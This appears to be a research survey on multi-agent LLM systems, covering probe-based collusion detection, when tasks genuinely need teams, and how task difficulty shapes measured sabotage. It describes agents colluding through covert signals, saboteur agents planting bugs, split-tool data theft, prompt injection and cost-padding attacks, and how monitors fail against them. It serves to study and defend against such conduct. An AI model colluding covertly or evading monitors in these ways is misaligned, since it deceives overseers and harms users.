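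Agents that coordinate secretly may still send messages that look normal. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of collusion inside the models instead. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

Rose and colleagues trained the probes on committee discussions in which some agents were told to collude. They then tested the probes, without further training, on other kinds of task, including sabotaged code reviews and slanted news coverage. In the test where collusion was hardest to spot by reading, agents playing blackjack passed each other secret signals about the cards in public messages that looked ordinary.

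The probes give each agent a score, and the detector has to combine these without knowing which agents might be colluding. Five agents can form 26 different groups of two or more. If p₀(X) is the probability of seeing the scores X when nobody colludes, and p_G(X) is their probability when group G colludes, the detector can look for the group that best explains the scores:

max over G of p_G(X) / p₀(X).

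It can also average this ratio over all the groups instead of taking the maximum. Which works better can depend on how many agents collude and how strongly the collusion shows in their activations. Rose and colleagues know of no method that is best in every case, and none was best in all their experiments.

On the blackjack task, the best method for each of four open-weight models had an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. An AUROC of 0.99 means that the method rates a randomly chosen colluding run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet read the transcripts and caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs, even after seeing examples of the probes' training data.

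These scores are for the best method on each model, which a developer might not be able to identify in advance. A developer also can't tell from a high AUROC where to set the detection threshold. Rose and colleagues cite a follow-up study in which probes still ranked runs well when colluding agents knew about the monitoring, but could catch far fewer colluding runs at a fixed threshold.

When agents began to collude without instructions, they almost never mentioned it. In one set of experiments, only 2 of 229 colluding runs described the coordination in the transcript. Probes trained on instructed collusion transferred only partly to these cases. Ye and Steinhardt found a similar gap between prompted and trained misbehaviour, which suggests that an instructed saboteur is an imperfect model of an agent that misbehaves on its own.

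Probes may work better on hard tasks than detectors that look for wrong answers, because an honest mistake may not look like collusion inside the model. This is still a guess, since Rose and colleagues changed the type of task but did not test whether the probes kept working as tasks became harder. Probes also require access to the model's internals, and for a closed frontier model, usually only the maker has this.

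Long tasks also give a detector that checks repeatedly more chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a run with 200 checks has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm. Rose and colleagues describe a standard solution, which is to accumulate evidence over the run. The detector starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each check by a number that averages at most 1 if the agents are honest. If it raises the alarm only when the score reaches 100, the chance of ever accusing an honest team is at most 1%, however long the run lasts. However, it usually takes longer to confirm real collusion this way.

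This guarantee depends on knowing how honest agents normally behave. If a developer sets up the detector on easy tasks, and honest agents look more suspicious when stuck on hard ones, the false alarm rate could be much higher than 1%.

### Which models and tasks these tests cover

The table compares the models and task difficulty in each study. Honest-team success is a rough guide to how hard the tasks were for those models.

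| Study | Agents' models | Defence run by | Honest-team success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and Pan, October 2025 | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-3B | 97–98% |
| *Among Us*, February 2026 | Qwen2.5-7B | 7B and 8B models | 12–89%, depending on the task and type of team |
| An and colleagues, April 2026 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B | Several methods | 58–60% on coding tasks in the defence tests |
| McAllister and colleagues, June 2026 | Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3, up to 27B | The same model as the team | 98% for the largest Qwen model |
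| Kachuee and colleagues, October 2026 | GPT-5.6-Terra, Grok-4.3, Muse-Glimmer-30B | Gemma 4 26B | 50–59% overall, 58–81% on ACIArena |
| Rose and colleagues, 2026 | Four open-weight models | Probes | Not a measure of their results |

Only Kachuee and colleagues tested models close to the frontier, and even GPT-5.6-Terra was not the strongest model available in October 2026. Their honest agents failed about half of the harmless tasks, which might suggest that MAS-Guard has already passed a test on hard tasks.

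But a model can score low on tasks that aren't hard. On TAMAS, GPT-5.6-Terra made only 19% of the tool calls that the harmless tasks required. GPT-4o, a much older model, made 79% of them when Kavathekar and colleagues ran the benchmark. These office-style tasks are unlikely to be harder for GPT-5.6-Terra than for GPT-4o. The two studies may have used different team setups, or the newer model may have finished some tasks without the expected tools.

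ACIArena gives a better indication of difficulty, but GPT-5.6-Terra's teams already solved 81% of the sample. A more direct test would compare a detector's false alarms on easy and hard tasks, using the same agents, attack and detector for both. None of these studies reports that comparison in its main results.

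## Which tasks still need more than one agent?

Even a task that the strongest models fail may not need a team. Whether a team helps depends on how the task divides up, which model the agents run on, and what resources the single agent used for comparison gets.

### Four reasons to use a team

A developer might need more than one agent for any of these reasons:

- The agents have different information. *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025) describes Minecraft tasks in which the experimenters withhold the crafting plan from individual agents, so the agents have to explain the steps to each other.
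- The agents have different tools or permissions. For example, one can read customer accounts and another can issue refunds.
- The work does not fit in one agent's context (the text a model can take in at once), or would take one agent too long.
- An independent reviewer catches mistakes that the agent doing the work would miss.

A task can be impossible for any one agent when the information or permissions it requires are split between several. A long task or the lack of a reviewer usually only makes an agent working alone more likely to fail, so researchers have to measure how much a team helps.

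### A test of team dependence

Robotics has a precise definition that carries over fairly well. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAWAM*, describe each robot k by its capabilities E_k: what it can observe, where it can reach and what it can move. Feas(V; E) equals 1 if a single robot with capabilities E could achieve the goal V, and 0 otherwise. A task needs several robots if

Feas(V; E_k) = 0 for every robot k, and Feas(V; E_1 ∪ … ∪ E_N) = 1.

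A task needs a team if no robot can do it alone, but a single robot with all their capabilities could. In one such task, a robot puts a bowl in a shared zone and another carries it to a place the first can't reach. To find out why a task needs a team, one robot is given its partner's cameras, reach or arms, one at a time. The first of these that makes the task possible is the reason, which for the bowl is reach. The software also delays or freezes one robot to check that the task depends on that robot.

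For language agents, we can replace cameras, reach and arms with information, tools and budget. Agents succeed on some attempts and fail on others, so success rates should replace the zeros and ones. This gives two tests:

- Access test: the team's success rate exceeds that of every member working alone with its own information and tools.
- Merger test: the team's success rate exceeds that of one agent with the same model, all the team's information and tools, and the team's total budget.

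In both tests, the gap should be larger than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose a team solves 70% of tasks and its best member alone solves 5%. If a merged agent solves 72%, the tasks need a team only because access is divided among its members. If the merged agent solves 45%, the team has an advantage that divided access doesn't explain.

The access test is enough for robots because they can't merge their bodies. The merger test matters much more for language agents, because a developer can often merge them by editing a configuration file.

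### Teams and single agents on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues ran something close to the merger test. They first published the study in December 2025 and later extended it to 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team structure. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave teams and single agents the same tools, prompts and limit on total steps.

They compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. A centralised team has an orchestrator, a decentralised team debates, and a hybrid team has an orchestrator and lets workers message each other. The table shows average success rates for the best and worst teams they report.

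| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | About 55%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | About 21%, independent |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | About 56%, independent |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 35.0%, independent | 27.8%, centralised |
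| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
| PlanCraft (Minecraft planning) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |

Teams made a large difference on only two benchmarks, helping on financial analysis and hurting on PlanCraft. Financial analysis is easy to divide, since one agent can read the news while another searches company filings. Crafting an item in PlanCraft may take three steps: looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. One team assigned the lookup and an inventory check to separate agents, although neither task needed its own agent, and used up its budget on messages.

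Difficulty alone doesn't explain these results. Single agents did about equally badly on financial analysis, web research and command-line tasks, but only financial analysis gained much from a team.

### Is there a threshold at 45%?

Kim and colleagues also looked for a general rule. They fitted a regression that predicts success from the model's ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's success rate and several measures of coordination. In standardised units, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

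0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate. This is zero at P = 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%. Below that, the regression predicts that more agents help, and above it that they hurt.

The threshold is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if we treat the 0.236 as exact, the threshold could lie anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7 standard deviations from the mean. There are also exceptions to the average pattern. A decentralised team helped slightly on Workbench, although the single agent scored well above 45%, and a centralised team hurt performance on Terminal-Bench, although the single agent scored well below 45%.

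In a separate check, the rule correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent. But Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that each case had only 20 tasks. They add that the 0.236 is no longer statistically significant after correcting for related runs, and that Kim and colleagues present the threshold as a practical guide rather than a universal law.

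Yang and Shi tested the rule on customer service, where an agent talks to a simulated customer and has to follow company policy. Their team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database, and a policy adviser. They ran about 7,950 conversations about airlines, retail and telecoms with six cheap or small models, under a token limit based on the single agent's own use. (Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write.)

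With the main customer simulator, the team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and domain, and tied in the other. In the 12 combinations used for the main estimate, it trailed by an average of 28 percentage points. The rule predicted that the team would do better in two combinations, but it trailed by 13 and 22 points in those. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens as the single agent typically did.

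This counts against applying the 45% rule to customer service, but the team was seriously flawed. Its orchestrator planned without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was ordered to change records, it followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi had prepared a fix but did not run the full experiment with it. The results also varied too much between models and domains to determine whether the benefit of a team shrinks as the single agent improves. With a different customer simulator, the team beat the single agent by 10 points instead of tying with it.

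### Why such thresholds are hard to establish

How much a team appears to help depends heavily on the baseline. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) examined nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a team beat a single attempt by one agent. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single agent could answer several times, usually with a vote among its answers.

In one set of experiments, single attempts were right 67.0% of the time and debates among five agents 71.5%. A vote on the debaters' first answers, before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time. The gain over single attempts came from having five answers, and the discussion made the result worse.

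Under PACE's rule for fair comparisons, the experimenter chooses which resources to match, such as thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, the number of independent answers, and calls to outside tools. Showing that a team helps requires it to beat a single-agent baseline that uses at least as much of each chosen resource. Showing that it doesn't help requires a baseline that does at least as well while using no more of any chosen resource than the team does.

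A fair baseline can be surprisingly expensive. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads only the other agents' latest messages. The debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the share of one answer's total tokens that the model writes itself. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompt (r = 0.5), this equals 20 answers. A vote of five would be too small to show that the debate was worth its cost.

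By this standard, Kim and colleagues matched resources only approximately. They capped the number of steps, but estimate that their teams needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. If the teams did use more computation, their losses are more convincing, but some of their gain on financial analysis may come from the extra computation.

Even with perfect accounting, there may be no single threshold to find. Suppose that in each round of debate, a wrong agent becomes right with probability a, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability b. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that discussion lowers accuracy once the agents' initial accuracy exceeds

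a / (a + b).

If a is 30% and b is 10%, the threshold is 75%. If we swap the two numbers, it is 25%. This model ignores that real agents' chances of changing their minds also depend on how many others disagree. Still, the model shows why a threshold from one group of agents need not apply to another.

### The argument that one agent does at least as well

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, make a more general argument against teams. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages passed between agents in a team. Since the team writes M from C, the data processing inequality says that

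I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing tells us about another. A summary can lose information about the answer, but it can't add any. An agent that sees C could also write the summary itself and then answer from it. An ideal single agent therefore does at least as well as a team whose members answer from messages.

The tests used questions that require combining several facts, and compared a single agent with five kinds of team across four models. With 1,000 thinking tokens, the single agent averaged 41.8% and the best kind of team 38.8%. With 10,000, they were nearly equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams did clearly better only with 100 tokens, which left hardly any room for reasoning.

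The argument holds only if one agent can see everything and use all of it equally well. Real models often lose track of details in long or messy contexts. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the context with random ones, the single agent still did better than a team working in sequence. When they replaced 70%, the team did clearly better.

By the same kind of argument, discussion can add information only if the agents have different evidence, and even then they may fail to use it. In *PACE*, agents with different pieces of evidence debated multiple-choice questions and did worse than random guessing. Dividing information among agents therefore does not guarantee that a benchmark measures successful teamwork.

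### The argument that teams gain more on longer tasks

Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reach the opposite conclusion for tasks with many steps. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability σ, so it completes d steps with probability σ^d. A team has N agents attempt each step independently. If at least one is right, a selector picks a correct answer with probability r. The team then completes the task with probability

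[r(1 − (1 − σ)^N)]^d.

Suppose σ = 0.9, N = 3 and r = 0.98. On a 10-step task, the single agent succeeds 35% of the time and the team 81%. On a 50-step task, these rates fall to 0.5% and 35%, so the ratio of the team's success rate to the single agent's rises from about 2 to 67. This ratio grows without limit as the task gets longer, because the team's small advantage at each step compounds.

But the team makes three attempts at every step, while the single agent makes only one. A single agent could also try each step three times and choose among its answers. The formula assumes that the attempts fail independently, although copies of the same model often make the same mistakes.

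### When a fresh context is worth the handoff

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, argue that these results conflict mainly because they rest on different assumptions about context and computation. In their model, a single agent makes more mistakes as it accumulates text, which they call the attention tax. In a team, each new agent starts with a short note instead of the full history, and the note may leave out something important, which they call the handoff tax.

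Suppose an agent reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. If a step with c tokens of context fails with probability ε(c), its cost is −log(1 − ε(c)). Adding up these costs over all the steps gives minus the log of the probability that the whole task succeeds. If each token of context raises the cost of a step by λ, each step adds k tokens, a note has s tokens and each handoff costs h, then a new agent for every step beats a single agent when the number of steps exceeds

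2(h + λs) / (λk).

In the example, λ = 0.000005, k = 400, s = 300 and h = 0.02, which gives a threshold of 21.5 transactions. One agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions. From 22 onwards, handing off after every step works better than using one agent, but handing off every four or five transactions would be better still because each handoff carries a penalty.

If extra context does no harm, λ is zero and handoffs are never worthwhile. This matches Tran and Kiela's conclusion for an agent that uses its context perfectly. Tang, Liang and colleagues address a different question, repeated attempts. With equal budgets, voting over many attempts eventually beats longer thinking only if the attempts rarely fail together. Both papers can therefore be right about the cases they model.

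Anchan and Sen tested the model by running gpt-oss-20b, a small LLM, on 100 ledgers at each length. They compared one long conversation with a series of fresh agents that each handled five transactions. A run succeeded if every transaction except fees was right and each note passed on the balance correctly.

| Transactions | Single agent, predicted | Single agent, observed | Fresh agents, predicted | Fresh agents, observed |
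|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The predictions used only measurements of the single agent and of separate handoffs, and they came quite close. But Anchan and Sen decided how to analyse the data after all the runs were complete, so this was not a true forecast. The crossover predicted by the model, at about 10 transactions, was also shorter than any ledger they tested. The fresh agents wrote about twice as many tokens as the single agent on the shortest ledgers, but about the same number on the longest.

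The fresh agents worked one after another on the same model, so a single agent that periodically cleared its context and left itself a note would be the same system. Their success shows that a fresh context helps, but it doesn't show that the task needs a second agent. The crossover should come later for models that handle long contexts better, so a task that needs fresh agents today may not need them with future models.

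The model treats a reviewer in a similar way. Suppose an agent gets a step wrong 10% of the time, and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors it can see and has the agent try again. If the reviewer shares none of the agent's blind spots, the error rate falls to 2.8%. If it shares the agent's blind spot half the time, the rate falls only to 6.4%. Anchan and Sen suggest that reviewers with a fresh context share fewer blind spots with the agent, but did not test this.

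### How GPT-5 went from 57.0% to 96.5%

The most impressive evidence Anchan and Sen cite for using a team comes from *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Each problem in its test contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades. The model has to work out when each investor could have reached a target profit or loss, and then which investor got there first or last.

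When GPT-5 answered each problem five times and took a vote, it scored 57.0%. A multi-agent system designed by experts scored 96.5% and, according to Anchan and Sen, cost only 16% more. One agent turned the problem into a structured list, others found the relevant prices, and still others did the calculations. Ordinary Python code assigned the work for each investor and made the final comparison.

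The jump is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show how much the extra agents contributed. Unlike the baseline, the expert system also had better instructions and a program that handled the coordination. A fairer comparison would let one agent use the same program and work through the investors in turn, clearing its context each time.

Jwalapuram and colleagues tested six frameworks that design or adjust teams automatically. The five-answer vote usually matched or beat them, often for less than a tenth of the cost. The main exception was a set of very hard mathematics problems, where teams clearly helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro but not the weaker models. Likewise, the expert system on the share-price problems raised GPT-4o's score only from 22.1% to 22.6%. Whether a task needs a team therefore depends partly on the model, and a test on a weak model can miss that need.

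### What a benchmark should show

A competent developer wouldn't build a team that does worse than one agent with the same resources. On PlanCraft, one agent scores 57% and teams score at most 35%. An attack on such a team might succeed, but the obvious fix would be to replace the team with one agent.

A benchmark should therefore report the merger test for each model it uses. The single agent should have all the team's tools and at least as large a budget, and be allowed to vote over several answers or clear its context. Dividing up the tools, as Kavathekar and colleagues did, can make a task pass the access test, but does not show that the team beats a merged agent. Hagag and colleagues ran single agents alongside their teams. Their most dangerous browser team completed only slightly more of the harmless tasks than the single agent, so those tasks hardly needed a team.

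Experimenters should also remove or freeze each agent in turn to check whether the team's result depends on it. In one of the automatic frameworks, GPT-5 agents agreed unanimously and immediately in more than 90% of cases. In another, the final answer rarely came from the later rounds of work. Compromising an agent whose work the team ignores would do little damage, even without a defence.

A team's success when all its agents are honest can still underestimate the value of an agent included for security. A reviewer may add nothing to an honest team but still stop a saboteur, as the tester and fixer did in the HumanEval experiment. A benchmark can justify such an agent by showing that the system does better under attack with it than without it.

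### When the agents can't be merged

The strongest objection to the merger test is that many teams exist because different people own the agents. A customer's shopping agent and a shop's sales agent have different goals, and neither owner would let the other control both agents. Privacy law may stop two hospitals from pooling their patients' records. Developers may also deploy agents separately, with the agents only later starting to work together.

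The telecom tasks that Yang and Shi used are a simple example. The company can't have a single agent do the whole task, because its agent has the company's tools but only the customer can operate the customer's device. Yang and Shi report that GPT-4.1's success rate was about 18 percentage points lower in this setup than when the agent controlled everything.

The access test is the right one for systems like these if the agents' access is really separate. The benchmark should state who owns each agent and prevent agents from reading each other's private data. A coding team with one owner and one shared folder has no such separation, so this test doesn't justify using more than one agent there.

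Even an easy task can need more than one agent when the agents act for different people. For example, two people's assistants may need to agree on a meeting time without revealing either calendar. Almost any current model can do this easily, but an attacker who makes one assistant leak its owner's appointments still does real harm.

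## How task difficulty affects the measured damage of an attack

The attack drop is the fall in a team's success rate when it is attacked. It depends on how good the saboteur is, how often the honest team succeeds, and how well the other agents can make up for the damage. A simple illustrative model separates these three influences. The numbers in the first table are invented.

Let B be honest-team success and s the chance that the compromised agent spoils its own part of the work. Let q be the share of tasks that the other agents complete despite this, out of those the honest team would have solved. Then

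attack drop = B × s × (1 − q).

An attack causes the team to fail a task only if the honest team would have solved it, the saboteur spoils its part, and nobody repairs the damage. The table applies the formula to a saboteur that spoils its part 60% of the time.

| Task | B | q | Success under attack | Attack drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 95% | 95.1% | 2.9 points |
| Hard and team-dependent | 60% | 10% | 27.6% | 32.4 points |
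| Far too hard | 5% | 10% | 2.3% | 2.7 points |
| Easy but team-dependent | 98% | 10% | 45.1% | 52.9 points |

The saboteur looks almost harmless on the easy task because its teammates repair nearly everything. It looks just as harmless on the task that is far too hard, because the team would rarely succeed there even without a saboteur.

The largest drop, in the last row, comes from an easy task on which no other agent can replace the saboteur, so team dependence matters separately from difficulty. But if the agents share information and tools, strong models can usually redo each other's part of an easy task, so q is high. Hard tasks are useful mainly because they keep q low in such teams.

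### Applying the model to HumanEval

On HumanEval, sabotage lowered the Qwen 3.5 27B team's score by 53.7 points, even though the problems were easy for it. The team had no fixer, so no agent could change the engineer's code and q was zero.

Because q was zero, we can estimate s as the share of solved problems that sabotage turned into failures. McAllister and colleagues report the counts needed to calculate this share for each size of Qwen.

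| Qwen 3.5 | Problems the honest team solved (of 164) | Broken by sabotage | Estimate of s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 38 | 0 | 0% |
| 2B | 101 | 4 | 4% |
| 4B | 138 | 4 | 3% |
| 9B | 150 | 34 | 23% |
| 27B | 160 | 88 | 55% |

When the 27B team had a tester and fixer, sabotage broke one of its problems instead of 88. The engineer probably planted the same bugs both times, since the experimenters had removed randomness from the models' output. If so, q rose from zero to 87/88, or about 99%. The problems and the saboteur were the same in both versions, so the low q in the first came from the team's setup.

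This describes the drops but doesn't really test the model, because some choice of s and q can reproduce any drop between zero and B. It does help explain why the smallest team lost nothing, since the team's low success rate limits the drop to 23 points. The engineer was also very poor at sabotage and broke none of the team's 38 correct solutions.

The formula can't produce a negative drop, meaning a higher score under attack, but one occurred in a test with a different set of prompts and no fixer. Gemma 3 4B's sabotaged team failed 16 problems that the honest team had solved, but it solved 32 that the honest team had failed, so the score rose from 30.5% to 40.2%. McAllister and colleagues suggest that the more detailed malicious prompt may have kept the small model focused on writing code.

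### Thefts, forbidden actions and extra costs

A team can't undo a data theft by redoing the saboteur's work. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Shadows*, hid pieces of an attack in tools that different agents used. The pieces did nothing alone, but together they could steal data. Across five models and two benchmarks, the theft succeeded in 95% to 100% of runs, while the team's accuracy never fell by more than five points. A team running on GPT-4.1 scored 95% on database tasks with or without the attack, so the attack drop was zero even though every theft succeeded.

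Neither B nor q limits the damage from a theft or another forbidden action, so the case for hard tasks is weaker for these outcomes. A hard task may also hide the danger, because a team that gets stuck early may never open the data. The attack by Zhu and colleagues worked only once the agents had used all the tampered tools, so it would have failed against a team that gave up halfway, without any defence stopping it.

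The attacker's goal can also be too hard for the agents to complete. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gave web agents easy jobs, such as commenting on a post, and planted instructions to do something harmful, such as deleting a project. The agents began to follow the planted instructions in 16% to 86% of cases but reached the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. The paper attributes the gap to the agents' limited abilities. Those models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably complete more of the attacks they begin. A test of forbidden actions can therefore use easy tasks, but it needs models capable of carrying out the attack.

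Some attacks aim only to waste money or time. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) studied teams with no orchestrator, in which each agent does part of a task and chooses which agent gets the rest. It ran the teams on gpt-6.1-sol and Qwen3.8-27B and measured wrong answers, extra costs and leaks separately. At worst, a single malicious agent made every task fail, increased token use 7.7 times, or extracted 94% of the relevant past tasks from other agents' memories. One of the cost attacks pads the task with text that every later agent has to read. The final answer can still be correct, so a benchmark that checks only answers would miss this attack.

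### When failure looks like safety

CAMEL, the team that no attack could hijack on medical questions, was probably just too incompetent to carry out the attacker's instructions.

In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a more extreme case. They asked agents to explore a network of real research papers to which they had added fake papers that cite each other in circles. GPT-4o entered these traps in 94.6% of runs. Llama 3 70B entered them in only 5.6%, but it both retrieved a paper and followed a reference in only eight runs, and it entered a trap in seven of those. Zhan and colleagues call Llama's low rate "incapacity, not immunity" and treat such an agent as untested.

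An attack can also fail because the attackers are incompetent. In the TAMAS benchmark (Kavathekar et al.), a collusion attack counts as successful only if both malicious agents use their attack tools. When GPT-4o agents took turns in a fixed order, both malicious agents did so in 6% of runs, and at least one did in 48%. The low success rate is probably due more to poor coordination between the attackers than to resistance from the rest of the team.

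Many benchmarks don't give readers enough information to notice such cases. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 24 of 40 behavioural benchmarks for agents measure only safety. Without a measure of ordinary performance, a low attack success rate is hard to interpret.

### Separating incompetence from robustness

The simplest remedy is to report the team's success both with and without the attack. Readers can then work out the relative drop, which is the attack drop divided by honest-team success, B. In the model, this equals s × (1 − q), so it does not depend on B. The relative drop is 54% for all three invented tasks with a q of 10%, including the one that is far too hard. However, the relative drop does not correct for masking, so it is only 3% on the ordinary easy task. It is also unreliable when B is very low. If the honest team solves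 five of 100 tasks, one more failure under attack raises the relative drop by 20 percentage points.

For thefts and forbidden actions, experimenters can leave out runs in which the agent never encounters the attack. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MobileWorldSafety*, did this with 142 phone tasks in which the agent comes across malicious instructions in places such as emails, web pages and calendar entries. They sort runs into five outcomes:

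- The agent carries out the attack.
- It carries out part of the attack.
- It resists and finishes the user's task.
- It resists but fails the user's task.
- It never reaches the malicious instruction.

Gemini 3 Pro failed to reach the attack instruction in 12 of its 142 runs, and MAI-UI-8B, a small model built to operate phones, failed to reach it in 53 of 142. Across all runs, attacks at least partly succeeded 61% of the time on Gemini and 25% on MAI-UI-8B. Excluding the runs that never reached the instruction raises these rates to 66.9% and 40.4% and shrinks the gap from 36 percentage points to 26. The small model may still seem more resistant to attacks than it is, because the instructions it reached were probably in the easier tasks.

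Another option is to pair each harmful task with a harmless one that requires similar skills. Tur, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *SafeArena*, did this with 250 pairs of web tasks. Their normalised safety score is

1 − (pairs in which the agent completes both tasks) / (pairs in which it completes the harmless task).

Suppose an agent completes 50 of the 250 harmless tasks and the harmful partners of 20 of those 50. Its safety score is 0.6, because it did the harmful version of 40% of the tasks it had shown it could do. Its completion rate across all the harmful tasks may be only 8%, which would make it seem fairly safe.

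*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) also reports attack success among only the attacked runs in which the agent completed the original task. This is useful for measuring theft because it shows how often a user who gets the right result is robbed anyway. It would be a poor measure of sabotage because it excludes the runs in which the saboteur ruined the task.

TAMAS combines safety and ordinary performance in its Effective Robustness Score (ERS). For each type of attack, Kavathekar and colleagues first calculate

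R₁ + 0.5R₂ − 0.5R₃ − R₄,

where the four terms are the percentages of runs in which the team refuses at once, refuses after starting, tries but fails, and carries out the attack. They rescale the results to run from 0 to 100 and average them over the attacks to get a safety score S. P is the average percentage of the required tool calls that the team makes on harmless tasks. Then

ERS = 2SP / (S + P).

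ERS is the harmonic mean of the safety score (S) and the percentage of required calls made (P). It stays low if either part is low, so a team can't get a high score by being safe but doing little of the task. The highest ERS was 80.7, for Llama 3.1 8B agents working in sequence in CrewAI, with S = 91.5 and P = 72.2. GPT-4o made more of the required calls in the same setup (85.4%), but its ERS was 52.1 because its safety score was only 37.5.

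ERS has serious gaps as a measure of sabotage. P comes from runs without an attack, and the rest of the formula doesn't measure whether the team finishes the user's task while under attack. Making the right tool calls is also not the same as finishing the task. A failed attack lowers the safety score by the same amount whether the agents carried it out badly or an honest teammate stopped it. The separate scores are more informative than ERS, because a team with S = 90 and P = 30 gets the same ERS, 45, as one with S = 30 and P = 90, although the first hardly works and the second is easy to attack.

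None of these scores reveals masking, which experimenters can detect only by checking the work partway through. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) recommends such checkpoints for single agents on long security tasks. The final success rate was a poor guide on two of its tasks, because agents were at the performance ceiling on one and rarely reached the step the experimenters wanted to compare on the other. In a team, one checkpoint could record whether the compromised agent spoiled its part, and a later one whether the others repaired it. This would give separate estimates of s and q.

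### How many runs a test needs

Task difficulty also affects the cost of detecting an attack's damage. Suppose experimenters run one set of tasks without the attack and a different set with it, and the true success rates are p₁ and p₂. The number of runs they need in each set is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 comes from two common choices, a 5% significance level and 80% power. With these, the test finds a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and detects a real difference of the assumed size 80% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for planning model evaluations this way, and *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does the calculation.

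Detecting a fall from 60% to 50% takes about 385 runs in each set. A fall from 98% to 95% takes about 585 because the difference is smaller, even though scores near 98% vary less from one sample to another. In ORBIT, collusion fell from 30% to 24% under the dual-LLM defence, based on 50 runs with the defence and 50 without it. Confirming a fall of that size would take about 855 of each.

Detecting the saboteur in the first table would take about 600 runs per set on the easy task, 33 on the hard team-dependent task and 750 on the task that is far too hard. The hard team-dependent task therefore saves money only if each run costs less than about 18 times as much as one on the easy task.

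Experimenters can usually save more by running the same tasks with and without the attack. Some tasks are harder than others, and pairing the runs stops that variation from blurring the comparison. If b is the share of tasks that the attack breaks and c is the share that only the attacked team solves, the number of pairs they need is about

n = 7.85 × [b + c − (b − c)²] / (b − c)².

Detecting the fall from 60% to 50% takes about 70 pairs if the attacked team never solves a task that the honest team failed. If only the honest team solves 15% of tasks and only the attacked team solves another 5%, it takes about 150 pairs. If a task's result without the attack doesn't help predict its result with the attack, pairing has no benefit and the number is again 385.

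On HumanEval, for example, sabotage of Gemma 3 4B without a fixer caused failures on 14 problems that were solved without sabotage and a success on one that was not, a drop of 7.9 points. The paired test gives p = 0.001, which is strong evidence of real damage. An unpaired test on the same scores would have given a p-value of about 0.14, and the experimenters might have concluded that the sabotage did nothing.

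The gain there was unusually large because the models' output involved no randomness. Models in normal use often answer the same question differently each time, so it also helps to run each task several times and average the results. For two typical models that solve about half of HumanEval, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that the smallest statistically significant difference is about 11 points for unpaired runs, 8 for paired runs, and 2 to 4 for paired runs with averaging. But repeated runs do not replace a varied set of tasks. According to *evalci*, treating repeated runs as independent makes results look more certain than they are, so ten runs on each of 50 tasks provide less evidence than one run on each of 500.

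### A usable range of difficulty

It is reasonable to measure sabotage on tasks where an honest team succeeds between 30% and 80% of the time. This range is a judgement, and no study has established it.

One argument for it comes from letting q vary with difficulty. If the other agents can repair a spoiled part about as often as the honest team solves the whole task, then q = B and the attack drop is s × B × (1 − B), which is largest when the honest team succeeds half the time. The table uses s = 0.6 again, with unpaired runs.

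| Honest-team success | Attack drop | Runs needed per set |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 points | About 660 |
| 30% | 12.6 points | About 175 |
| 50% | 15.0 points | About 165 |
| 80% | 9.6 points | About 315 |
| 90% | 5.4 points | About 595 |
| 98% | 1.2 points | About 2,860 |

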